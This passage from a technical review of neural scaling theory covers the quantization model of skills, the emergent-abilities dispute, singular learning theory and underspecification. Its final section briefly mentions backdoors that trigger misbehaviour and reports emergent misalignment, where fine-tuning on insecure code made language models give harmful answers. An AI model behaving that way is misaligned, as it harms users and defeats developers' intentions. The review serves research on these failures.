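The theory predicted the exponents less accurately than the qualitative behavior. It gave 0.29 for training steps, but the measured value was 0.45. Learning time grew as $p_k^{-0.81}$ instead of $p_k^{-1}$, but using the measured rate in the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to 0.35. When $\alpha$ was small, the loss also fell faster with data than predicted. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to stopping training early, since the number of subtasks the networks could eventually learn grew at about the predicted rate. Because they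 built both the separate subtasks and the power law into the data, the experiment shows that smooth scaling can arise this way but doesn't show that it does in language.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, added training dynamics, which the original model lacked. They represent each skill by a product of two weights, as in a mode of a deep linear network, so the skill's strength follows the same S-shaped curve, at a speed proportional to $p_k$. Their exponents for parameters, data and steps agree with those of Michaud and colleagues, and they also give an exponent for compute, $\alpha/(\alpha+2)$.

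Their model has the skills built in, whereas a real network needs time to discover them. To account for this delay, they fitted one constant to a network learning a single parity task. They then predicted when a two-layer network would learn each of five tasks, and the predictions followed the measured curves closely. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the fifth skill should take about 13 times as long as the first. The test covers only five skills of equal difficulty, but few models in this field have predicted the timing of sudden gains.

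The optimiser can change this timing. Liu, Liu and colleagues used Adam to train a network on two parity tasks, one appearing a tenth as often as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than ten times as long, and started to improve rapidly just as the network finished learning the common one. They call this the Domino effect. It is easiest to understand for an extreme version of Adam that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient. The common skill determines nearly all the signs until its own gradient vanishes, and then the network learns the next skill at full speed.

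If skills are learned one after another like this, the $k$th takes time proportional to $k$ instead of $k^{\alpha+1}$, and the exponent for training steps rises from $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ to $\alpha$. In Liu and colleagues' runs on multitask sparse parity, the best Adam settings usually gave exponents between these two values. Liu and colleagues also let skills correspond to overlapping directions in weight space. Loss then fell as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of about 0.34, even at $\alpha = 0$, where the original model predicts no power law.

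### The search for skills in language models

No one knows which skills language requires, so Michaud and colleagues looked for signs of them in Pythia, a family of open models. They measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for seven models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding the parameters that encode the vocabulary. The average loss of the six smallest models fell as a power of the parameter count, with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model did not fit the curve.

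On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one network size, but on most it fell at several sizes. The model can explain the second pattern only if those tokens rely on several skills at once. Michaud and colleagues call the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, terms borrowed from genetics. The polygenic explanation is hard to refute because any smooth curve could be the sum of enough small steps. The researchers also trained only one network of each size, so some of the abrupt drops may be noise. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete.

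They then tried to identify individual skills. If a network predicts two tokens by the same internal mechanism, the gradients of its loss on those tokens should point in similar directions. They excluded tokens that a model could have copied from earlier in the text, chose 10,000 others that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped these by the similarity of their gradients. Many of the 400 groups had a recognizable pattern. One contained different number tokens that each continued a numerical sequence.

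If the groups correspond to skills, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law. The loss exponent $\alpha = 0.083$ implies a slope of $-1.08$, and "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" reports a measured slope of $-1.24$. The paper estimates the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so it counts this as agreement. The test is weak, because slopes within that uncertainty imply very different scaling. A slope of $-1.24$ means $\alpha = 0.24$, and halving the loss would then take 18 times as many parameters, compared with about 4,200 times at $\alpha = 0.083$. On multitask sparse parity, where the true slope was $-1.4$, the same method gave about $-1.1$.

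### Skills that build on other skills

The original model also assumes that skills are independent, so that frequency alone determines the order in which they are learned. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a task where this assumption fails. Each of four subtasks was to compute the parity of 4 bits, and a composite task was to compute the parity of all 16. Of 40 networks trained on an equal mixture of the five tasks, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite task learned it, even though they saw five times as many examples of it. The researchers call their task fairly contrived, and it is unclear how often ordinary text contains such strong dependencies.

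Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, build dependence into the theory. The time to learn a skill becomes

$$T_k \propto \frac{\kappa_k}{p_k}$$

where $\kappa_k$ measures how hard the skill is for a network that already has certain others. Computing $x^8$ from nothing is difficult, for example, but a network that can square a number only has to do so three times. They tested the rule on parity tasks arranged in a hierarchy. If questions about the composite tasks were 1.1 times as common as questions about their components, networks learned the components first. At five times as common, most composites came first. The same set of tasks can therefore have different orders of learning, depending on the mixture of data.

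With the task frequencies fixed, the parameter exponents were within 6% of the predictions. The data exponents were off by 10% to 27% and depended on which part of the curve was fitted.

Minniti and colleagues also studied a small transformer that learned from 300 examples to write numbers in English words. They extracted 13 candidate skills from its saved checkpoints and built a simplified model that matched the transformer's top choice 84.7% of the time. The skills for zeros inside a number, as in 3002, were weak, and the transformer made its largest errors on such numbers. They then wrote a short program for the task, trained a network with the program's structure, and used that network's internal signals as extra targets for an ordinary transformer. Accuracy on numbers with zeros inside them rose from 61.7% to 89.0%. This method required a task with a known program, and they have not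 tested the theory on natural language.

Other work questions how discrete the learning is. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that a network's internal features build up gradually before it suddenly masters a task, so a jump in performance can be the last step of a slow process. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the model in a way that suggests networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. Neither result removes the power law, which depends on how much of the total remains unlearned, not on how abruptly the network learns each skill.

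*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also applies the model to training on repeated text, deriving a joint law for model size and the amount of unique text. Repeating the same text adds no new rare skills, so a larger model helps less when unique text is scarce.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Language models appeared to provide real examples of skills that arrive suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This worried safety researchers, because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

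A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric creates most of these jumps. If a model gets each digit of an answer right independently with probability $q$, it gets all $m$ digits right with probability $q^m$. As $q$ rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 in larger models, accuracy on five-digit answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden jump. But the average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

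"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of metric, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on the GPT-3 family. Accuracy seemed to jump as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the correct option has the highest probability.

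Schaeffer and colleagues' account conflicts with the quantization model as well as with the claims about emergence. In the quantization model, the loss on a single task drops suddenly and only the average across tasks is smooth, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues hold that the loss on a single task is smooth too.

However, a smooth metric can hide a real change. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object to one proposed replacement, the Brier score, which sums the squared errors of the predicted probabilities. On questions where each of four options is correct equally often, a model that always gives A 100% has an average score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, a large improvement, although neither answers better than chance. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion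 that abilities appear once pretraining loss reaches a tipping point, and that continuous metrics do not remove it. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also argues that changing the metric does not smooth out every case, and gives modular arithmetic as an example.

The most informative evidence comes from repeating the same training many times. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using hundreds of random seeds. At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common outcome, which a researcher with a single run is likely to see, jumped from failure to success. The runs still split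 into two groups when accuracy was replaced with a continuous measure based on the loss.

They found a similar split in a pretrained language model. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and reset the final attention layer and the output layer differently in each. They then retrained the copies on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. With 5% test questions in the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. With 10%, some still scored close to zero and others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 reached at least 25%. A version three times as large did so reliably with the 10% mixture. Most of the jump therefore consists of learning to answer in the required format, a real but modest skill.

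Some jumps in performance come from the metric, and others occur because a network has learned something that an otherwise identical network has not. The results of Zhao and colleagues support the idea that skills are discrete, but not that every network learns them in the same order. Near the threshold, a skill's frequency and the model's size predict only the probability that a particular network will have the skill.

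### From loss to benchmark scores

Developers can forecast pretraining loss well, so they would like to convert it into scores on the tasks users care about. A common formula is

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

where $x$ is the loss on a validation text, $y$ is the score, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted constants. The quantization model gives a reason to doubt that any such formula will work for every task. In the example with $\alpha = 0.5$, learning the thousandth skill removes only about 0.05% of the loss that remains above the floor. A benchmark that depends on that skill could go from failure to success with no visible change in the average.

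Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often the formula holds by reanalyzing earlier results on 46 tasks. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them (39%). On the others, it fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, was very noisy or showed no trend.

The choice of validation text also mattered. On a test of conversational questions, models trained on the RedPajama corpus seemed to improve sooner than models trained on the C4 corpus when the researchers measured loss on C4, but later when they measured it on computer code. Even with the same validation text, results on a test of common sense followed a clean curve in one group's experiments and an irregular one in another's. The two groups' experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

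The 39% comes from one set of experiments, so it is not a general success rate. Lourie and colleagues say that better measurement may overcome some of the problems. In one case, no trend appeared only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. *Small-Scale Experiments*, an overview from August 2026, cites more favourable evidence that loss tracks ability across changes in size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. This fits the idea of skills with fixed frequencies. Changing the data changes the frequencies, so two models with equal loss may then have different skills.

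*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (January 2026) replaces the simple formula with a neural network that extends a model's accuracy curve, using the model's scores so far and its losses on individual tokens rather than its average loss. Across 66 tasks, the network's mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a fitted logistic curve, and it also worked for model families absent from its training data. However, it doesn't explain the curve, and it needs early scores to make a forecast. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead estimates the score developers can expect from a given pretraining budget after they have trained the model further for use.

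### Counting skills before training

Michaud and colleagues suggest that we could forecast a future ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. For parity tasks this is easy, because the experimenter sets the frequencies. For language, we would first need a definition of a skill that does not depend on the model's behaviour. Arithmetic could count as one skill or a thousand, and the choice changes the order in which skills are predicted to appear. The gradient method identifies skills only after a network has learned them, so it cannot count those still missing.

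Even a complete count would rank skills only by their use in prediction, regardless of whether anyone wants a network to learn them. If a misconception is as easy to learn as its correction but more common in the training text, the model predicts that a network will learn the misconception first.

Removing an unwanted skill from a trained network would be simple if each skill had its own neurons. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained networks on two families of parity tasks, then deleted as many neurons as they could without permanently losing a task from the first family. A little further training often brought back part of the second family too, though this varied with the random seed. The two families separated better when the researchers first trained on the tasks they wanted to keep, with a penalty that drives all the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero.

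## Singular learning theory and degenerate solutions

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of statistical models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. It measures a solution's complexity by how much the weights can change around it without raising the loss much. It predicts a preference for simple solutions when examples are few, and sudden switches to more complex and more accurate ones as examples accumulate. The quantization model also predicts sudden gains, but it orders them by how often each skill is useful, whereas in singular learning theory the order depends on the shape of the loss around each solution.

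### Free directions in weight space

A hidden unit contributes $a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$ to the output. If $a = 0$, the incoming weights $w$ can take any values without changing the function, so a unit with 100 inputs has 100 free weights. If two units have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their output weights matters. Researchers call this degeneracy. Because of it, the number of parameters overestimates the complexity of a trained network.

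The mathematician Sumio Watanabe replaced the count of parameters with a measurement of volume. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest value. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines $\lambda$ separately for each solution and illustrates it with two simple losses. For $w_1^2+w_2^2$, $\lambda$ is 1, so dividing $\epsilon$ by 100 divides the area by 100. For $w_1^2w_2^4$, $\lambda$ is 1/4, so the same change divides the area by only about 3.2. A model with $d$ parameters and no degeneracy has $\lambda = d/2$. The unused unit with 100 inputs adds 1/2 to $\lambda$, whereas 101 fully constrained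 weights would add 50.5.

Sharpness affects only the constant $c$. Lau and colleagues also prove that $\lambda$ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, so rescaling a network's layers cannot change $\lambda$, although it can change the sharpness.

The coefficient also measures how compressible a solution is. Specifying a solution to within a loss of $\epsilon$ takes about $\lambda\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ bits. For a tolerance of 0.001, that is about 200 bits if $\lambda = 20$, and about 5,000 for a model with 1,000 parameters and no degeneracy. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) builds on this link and estimates $\lambda$ for transformers. Wilson's bound on test error is lower for functions that compress well, and singular learning theory gives a reason to expect one idealised kind of training to find them.

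### The free-energy formula

That idealised learner is Bayesian, so it has a probability distribution over all possible weights $w$, whereas gradient descent ends with one set. It starts from a prior $\varphi(w)$, and after $n$ examples its updated distribution, the posterior, is proportional to $\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL(w)}$. Here $L(w)$ is the average loss on those examples, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct output.

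The posterior probability of a whole region depends on how low its loss is and on how many weights reach that loss. The factor $e^{-nL}$ becomes small once the loss is more than about $1/n$ above its minimum, so only a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$ counts. The total for the region is therefore roughly $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of this total is the free energy:

$$F \approx nL + \lambda\log n$$

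Watanabe's full formula also subtracts $(m-1)\log\log n$ and includes a term that stays bounded as $n$ grows. The region with the lowest free energy has most of the posterior probability.

If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the smaller $\lambda$ is more probable. With 1,000 examples, a solution with $\lambda = 5$ is about 1,000 times as probable as one with $\lambda = 6$. *Patterning* (2026) uses this principle, called internal model selection, to explain which of several equally accurate algorithms a model is most likely to learn.

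When the losses differ, the balance between loss and $\lambda$ changes with the amount of data. Suppose one solution has $L = 0.10$ and $\lambda = 5$, and another has $L = 0.09$ and $\lambda = 20$.

| Examples | Free energy of simple solution | Free energy of complex solution | Posterior share of complex solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 228.2 | almost 0 |
| 10,000 | 1,046.1 | 1,084.2 | almost 0 |
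| 14,000 | 1,447.7 | 1,450.9 | 4% |
| 15,000 | 1,548.1 | 1,542.3 | 99.7% |
| 20,000 | 2,049.5 | 1,998.1 | almost 100% |

The complex solution's extra accuracy makes up for its extra complexity only above about 14,400 examples. Increasing the data from 14,000 to 15,000 examples moves nearly all the probability to the complex solution, and the learner's loss drops from 0.10 to 0.09. The accuracy and complexity terms therefore explain both the preference for simplicity and the sudden transition.

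The threshold is less certain than it appears in the table. If the bounded terms of the two solutions differed by 10, the threshold would move by about 1,100 examples. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a post by a researcher sympathetic to the approach, warns that the errors can be far larger in networks with many parameters and finite data.

### Estimating the learning coefficient

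Exact values of $\lambda$ are hard to derive. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) obtains only upper bounds at the most degenerate solutions of a fairly small class of networks. Lau and colleagues instead estimate $\lambda$ from random sets of weights near the trained ones, $w^*$:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}$$

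The sampling favours weights with low loss, and a penalty keeps the samples close to $w^*$. If the loss curves upward in $d$ directions and is flat in the others, the average excess loss is $d/(2n\beta)$ and the estimate is $d/2$, so the flat directions add nothing. Lau and colleagues draw the samples by taking small gradient steps on random batches and adding random noise to each step.

The method gave accurate estimates for deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, where the true coefficients are known. In ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum each led to a lower estimate and better test accuracy, even among runs whose training loss had reached zero. The true coefficients of this network are unknown, so only the comparisons between runs are informative.

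### Transitions in small networks

The clearest prediction made in advance comes from a toy network that compresses six features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) showed that in some of the network's solutions, the features form the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon, which leaves out one feature, has $\lambda = 7$ and a loss of 0.0687, while a hexagon has $\lambda = 8.5$ and a loss of 0.0482. The hexagon fixes three more parameters (two coordinates and a bias), and each adds 1/2 to $\lambda$.

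The formula implies that the posterior should move from simpler to more complex polygons as the number of examples grows. Chen, Lau and colleagues sampled from the posterior and observed the main transition they had predicted. When they trained the network by stochastic gradient descent, each sudden drop in loss came with a jump in the estimated coefficient. They conjecture that a Bayesian transition underlies each of these drops. The theory predicts only the Bayesian transitions, so the gradient descent result suggests that training behaves similarly but does not test the theory.

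For larger networks nobody can list the solutions beforehand. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, therefore tracked the estimate through training and divided each run wherever it levelled off. One model was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. The divisions matched changes in what it could do:

| Training steps | Main change |
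|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts using position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads form that look at the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, which find an earlier copy of the current token and repeat what followed it |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The other model, with about 50,000 parameters, had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first ignored the examples, then learned to use them between steps 1,000 and 40,000, and later got worse on unusually large inputs. Measures of ordinary curvature did not clearly show the boundaries between these stages.

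Hoogland and colleagues set the boundaries before interpreting the stages, and runs with other random seeds gave similar boundaries. But the method finds when something changes without predicting what changes. The estimate fell during several stages, including the one in which the previous-token heads formed, whereas complexity rises in the worked example above and in deep linear networks that learn in stages. A fall in the estimate at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues consider a full explanation of these stages an open problem.

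Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied the reverse of grokking, in which a general solution appears and then gives way to memorisation. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences generated from a fixed set of linear rules. The number of rules ranged from 1 to 32,768, and was unlimited in one further case. A network can memorise the rules in the training set or use ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules. Memorising gives a lower training loss.

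With an intermediate number of rules, the transformers first approached ridge regression and then moved towards memorisation, so their error on new rules fell and later rose. Carroll and colleagues attribute this to a changing trade-off between loss and complexity, and they support the explanation with estimates of the competing solutions' learning coefficients. Other researchers had already observed the effect, so this is a retrodiction. The trade-off accounts for both the fall and the rise in error, whereas a preference for simplicity alone would not explain why the transformers moved away from ridge regression.

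### A test in a billion-parameter model

Researchers have since applied the estimator to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to another model with 9 billion. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, notes that related methods have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a billion-parameter model. However, it describes the evidence from tracking jumps in $\lambda$ as preliminary and mostly limited to small networks.

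Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, ran a stricter test on Pythia-1B, using the task of closing nested brackets correctly. They first removed or altered parts of the model and observed how its predictions changed, which let them identify 26 of its 144 components (attention heads and feedforward blocks) as the circuit for this task. They then compared these effects with the geometry of the loss at all 154 saved checkpoints.

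Ji and colleagues derived the prediction that a component should become more tightly constrained as it becomes more important. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's total curvature did correlate with changes in the damage caused by removing it, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend across the whole model. When they replaced each component's importance with the median over all components, the correlation was still 0.50.

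Ji and colleagues' measurements also raise doubts about earlier estimates in large models. The usual sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. A penalty strong enough to prevent this almost entirely determined the samples. Ji and colleagues instead kept their samples where the predictions stayed nearly the same. In that region, effects beyond ordinary curvature changed the estimate by only about 0.03% in one typical setting. No gap separated constrained directions from free ones, so the estimate kept growing as they counted directions with smaller and smaller curvature. This makes it hard to identify a single value of $\lambda$ in such a model.

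The wide-ranging sampler's estimate still correlated with how well the model represented the distance to the last unmatched bracket (0.46), which the local measurements missed. The test covers one model and one artificial task. On brackets in natural text, the correlation between estimated coefficients and importance at the end of training fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

### Which functions count as simple

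Even a perfect estimate of $\lambda$ would leave a gap in the explanation of generalisation. Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a small learning coefficient need not mean a simple function. It depends on how the weights encode functions. Skalse's example is a model with 15 weights:

$$f(x) = \theta_1x^4 + \theta_2\theta_3x^3 + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2 + \theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x + \theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}$$

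For the single data point $(1,1)$, Skalse concludes that $x^4$ has the lowest learning coefficient, although the natural guess is $f(x) = 1$. The function $x^4$ needs only one non-zero weight, which leaves the others much freer to vary.

The details of this example are wrong, but its argument still holds. A product of weights that must equal zero adds 1/2 to $\lambda$ however many weights it contains, so $\lambda$ is 5/2 for both functions. The extra freedom raises the multiplicity, which is 11 for $x^4$ and 7 for the constant, but this affects only the small $\log\log n$ term. The encoding $f(x) = \theta_1x^4 + \theta_2^5$ is a correct example, with $\lambda = 0.6$ for $x^4$ and $\lambda = 1$ for the constant. A Bayesian learner with this encoding meets the theory's assumptions and is strongly biased towards the more complicated function.

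Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of several of the experiments above, replied that the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than it needs can generalise at all. He agreed that it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. The theory reduces that question to why $\lambda$ is small for such networks and data. Murfet thought the theory was most useful for explaining transitions and emerging structure, and Skalse also thought it might help there.

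Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that the coefficient already takes the encoding into account, since it depends on the model, the prior and the data. He also cited Watanabe's theorem that a Bayesian learner's expected excess test loss approaches $\lambda/n$. With $\lambda = 20$ and $n = 10{,}000$ examples, that is 0.002. The theorem is about generalisation, but it takes $\lambda$ as given, and Skalse asks why $\lambda$ should be small for the functions we care about.

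Another reply gives a partial answer, using the example of a network with four hidden units fitted to data generated by a network with three. The surplus unit creates free directions and lowers $\lambda$, so functions that smaller networks can compute would be easier to learn. Zhang, Saxe and Latham use the same notion of simplicity in their account of learning in stages. Applying this argument to natural data requires the further assumption that the data come from something like a small network. Skalse expects low $\lambda$ to go with simplicity in neural networks, but holds that the theory has not explained why.

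### Sampling and gradient descent

A more common objection is that engineers do not train networks by Bayesian inference. *Math for AI safety* says that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent. Skalse does not share this objection and regards gradient descent as roughly similar to choosing at random among the weights that fit the data. Others in the discussion thought the difference mattered more, and one pointed to networks that memorise modular addition even though a general solution exists.

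In the experiments on transformers, Hoogland and Carroll and their colleagues also followed the estimate over training steps instead of the number of examples, which is $n$ in the free-energy formula. A Bayesian learner with a fixed dataset has a fixed posterior and no training steps. The formula doesn't contain a learning rate or a batch size either, yet both changed the estimated coefficient of ResNet18. The training process must therefore influence which solution a network reaches.

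### Symmetry and gradient noise

The physicist Liu Ziyin starts from the same degeneracy but uses the training process to explain which of the equivalent weights a network reaches. *Liu Ziyin's Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a summary of his papers written by the language model GPT-5.5 Pro, explains the central idea in terms of symmetries. A symmetry is a change of the weights that leaves the loss the same, such as doubling one layer and halving the next. Although the loss is equal for all the equivalent settings, gradient noise, weight decay and the finite size of the steps can make training favour some of them.

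The network $f(x) = uvx$ shows how. Every pair with $uv = 1$ computes the same function. If $g$ is the gradient of a batch's loss with respect to the product $uv$, one step of gradient descent changes $u$ to $u-\eta vg$ and $v$ to $v-\eta ug$. It follows that

$$u_{t+1}^2 - v_{t+1}^2 = (1-\eta^2g_t^2)\,(u_t^2-v_t^2)$$

Under gradient flow, the difference $u^2-v^2$ never changes, as in the deep linear networks of Saxe and colleagues. With finite steps, the difference shrinks whenever $g$ is not zero. Noisy labels or varied batches keep $g$ away from zero even at the minimum, so the weights drift along the curve $uv = 1$ until $u$ and $v$ have equal size. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a typical $g$ of 1, the difference halves in about 7,000 steps. In singular learning theory, every point on this curve has $\lambda = 1/2$, so the two main terms of the free energy are the same all along it.

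Under other symmetries, noise and weight decay can produce sparse weights, low-rank matrices or groups of identical units, depending on the kind of symmetry. The theory also covers steps too large for the usual smooth approximation. Near a minimum of curvature $h$, with learning rate $\eta$, the variance of the weights is $2/(2-\eta h)$ times what that approximation gives. This factor is 1.05 at $\eta h = 0.1$ and 10 at $\eta h = 1.8$, close to the edge of stability.

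Ziyin's work also explains flat solutions differently. In an exactly solved model from 2026, stochastic gradient descent tends toward solutions where the gradient varies little between batches. These solutions are often flat, but training can settle at a sharp one if the labels are noisier in some directions than in others.

Most support for this programme comes from theorems and solvable models, including deep linear networks. The ResNet18 results fit its general claim that learning rate and batch size help determine which solution training reaches, but Lau and colleagues were not testing Ziyin's equations. Listing the symmetries of a full-sized transformer is an open problem, so the theory cannot yet predict which of the transformer's equivalent solutions training will reach.

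## Failures that models of average loss do not foresee

The equivalent weights in Ziyin's examples all compute the same function, so it matters little which of them training reaches. The choice matters much more when different functions have the same test loss, because they may disagree on inputs that the data did not cover. Researchers have seen this happen in language models in ways they did not expect. In the clearest case, fine-tuning on insecure code made models give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

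### Two inputs that always agree

A linear model with two inputs computes $f(x) = w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The correct answer $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and in the training data both inputs always equal $y$. The output on this data is $(w_1+w_2)\,y$, so every pair of weights with $w_1+w_2=1$ fits it perfectly. If the second input flips sign when the model is used, while the first still equals $y$, the output becomes $(w_1-w_2)\,y$.

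| Weights | Test loss before the flip | Output after the flip | Squared error after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 0 | $y$ | 0 |
| $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0 | $-y$ | 4 |
| $(2, -1)$ | 0 | $3y$ | 4 |

The weights $(1,0)$ still give the right sign, $(0,1)$ always give the wrong sign, and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ give no answer. A theory that predicts only the loss gives the correct value, zero, for every row, so it cannot distinguish them. A million more examples of the same kind would not distinguish them either. The kernel formula for distribution shift can compute the last column, but only after someone has specified the flip.

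The same problem arises in practical networks, which do not reach zero test loss. If two classifiers are each wrong on 5% of inputs, they can disagree on as many as 10%. One might be right about every member of a group that makes up 5% of the population, while the other is wrong about all of them.

### Which solution training selects

A theory of training can predict more. In the linear model, the two inputs are identical during training, so gradient flow changes both weights by the same amount. Training therefore doesn't change the difference $w_1-w_2$ or the output on flipped inputs. The kernel gives the same result, because its value between a training input $(1,1)$ and a flipped input $(1,-1)$ is $1-1=0$.

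Suppose we train a deep linear network on the same data, with each weight the product of two equal weights. Each product then grows at a rate proportional to its size, so training preserves the ratio $w_1/w_2$ instead of the difference. If both models start with $w_1 = 0.01$ and $w_2 = 0.001$, both reach zero training loss, the linear model at about $(0.505, 0.495)$ and the deep model at about $(0.91, 0.09)$. After the flip, the linear model outputs only $0.009y$, while the deep model outputs $0.82y$, which is still a useful answer.

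The size of the inputs also matters. If the second input is three times as large as the first and the linear model starts from zero, the model relies mostly on the second input and outputs $-0.8y$ after the flip. Image classifiers that use only the simplest of several sufficient features are an extreme case of this uneven reliance.

A few training examples in which the inputs disagree would determine the weights, but only slowly. If the second input is flipped in 1% of the training examples, only the weights $(1,0)$ fit every example. The linear model learns the sum of the weights at a rate of 1.98 and their difference at a rate of 0.02, so the difference, which determines the model's behaviour when the second input is flipped, takes 99 times as long to learn. Meanwhile, the weights $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ have an average squared error of only 0.01, which is easy to overlook.

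These calculations require knowing the inputs, their sizes and the initial weights. For a language model, we would have to know which features of the text usually occur together and how strongly the network represents each one.

### Stress tests

McCoy, Min and Linzen gave an early example from language in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model, to classify whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. They then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

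In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data but differ in ways that matter in use. To find such differences, they used stress tests, which check requirements that the ordinary test set does not cover. They tested image classifiers on blurred and pixelated photographs, an eye disease detector on images from a type of camera absent from its training data, and language models on sentences that invite gender stereotypes. Networks that differed only in their random seed scored nearly the same on the ordinary test, but their scores on the stress tests often varied much more.

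Stress tests reveal only the differences that someone thinks to test for, such as vulnerability to adversarial examples. A backdoor is harder to find because it makes a network misbehave only on inputs that contain a particular trigger.

Larger language models still vary between runs, as Zhao and colleagues found with 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Model collapse and catastrophic overtraining also show up only in measurements other than the ordinary test loss. Both of those failures have explanations in simple models, but the next example is harder to explain that way.

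### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, a group led by Jan Betley and Owain Evans reported that a small amount of fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a language model behave badly in general. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means that a model's behaviour conflicts with human values or its developers' intentions. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, presents these results with further experiments.

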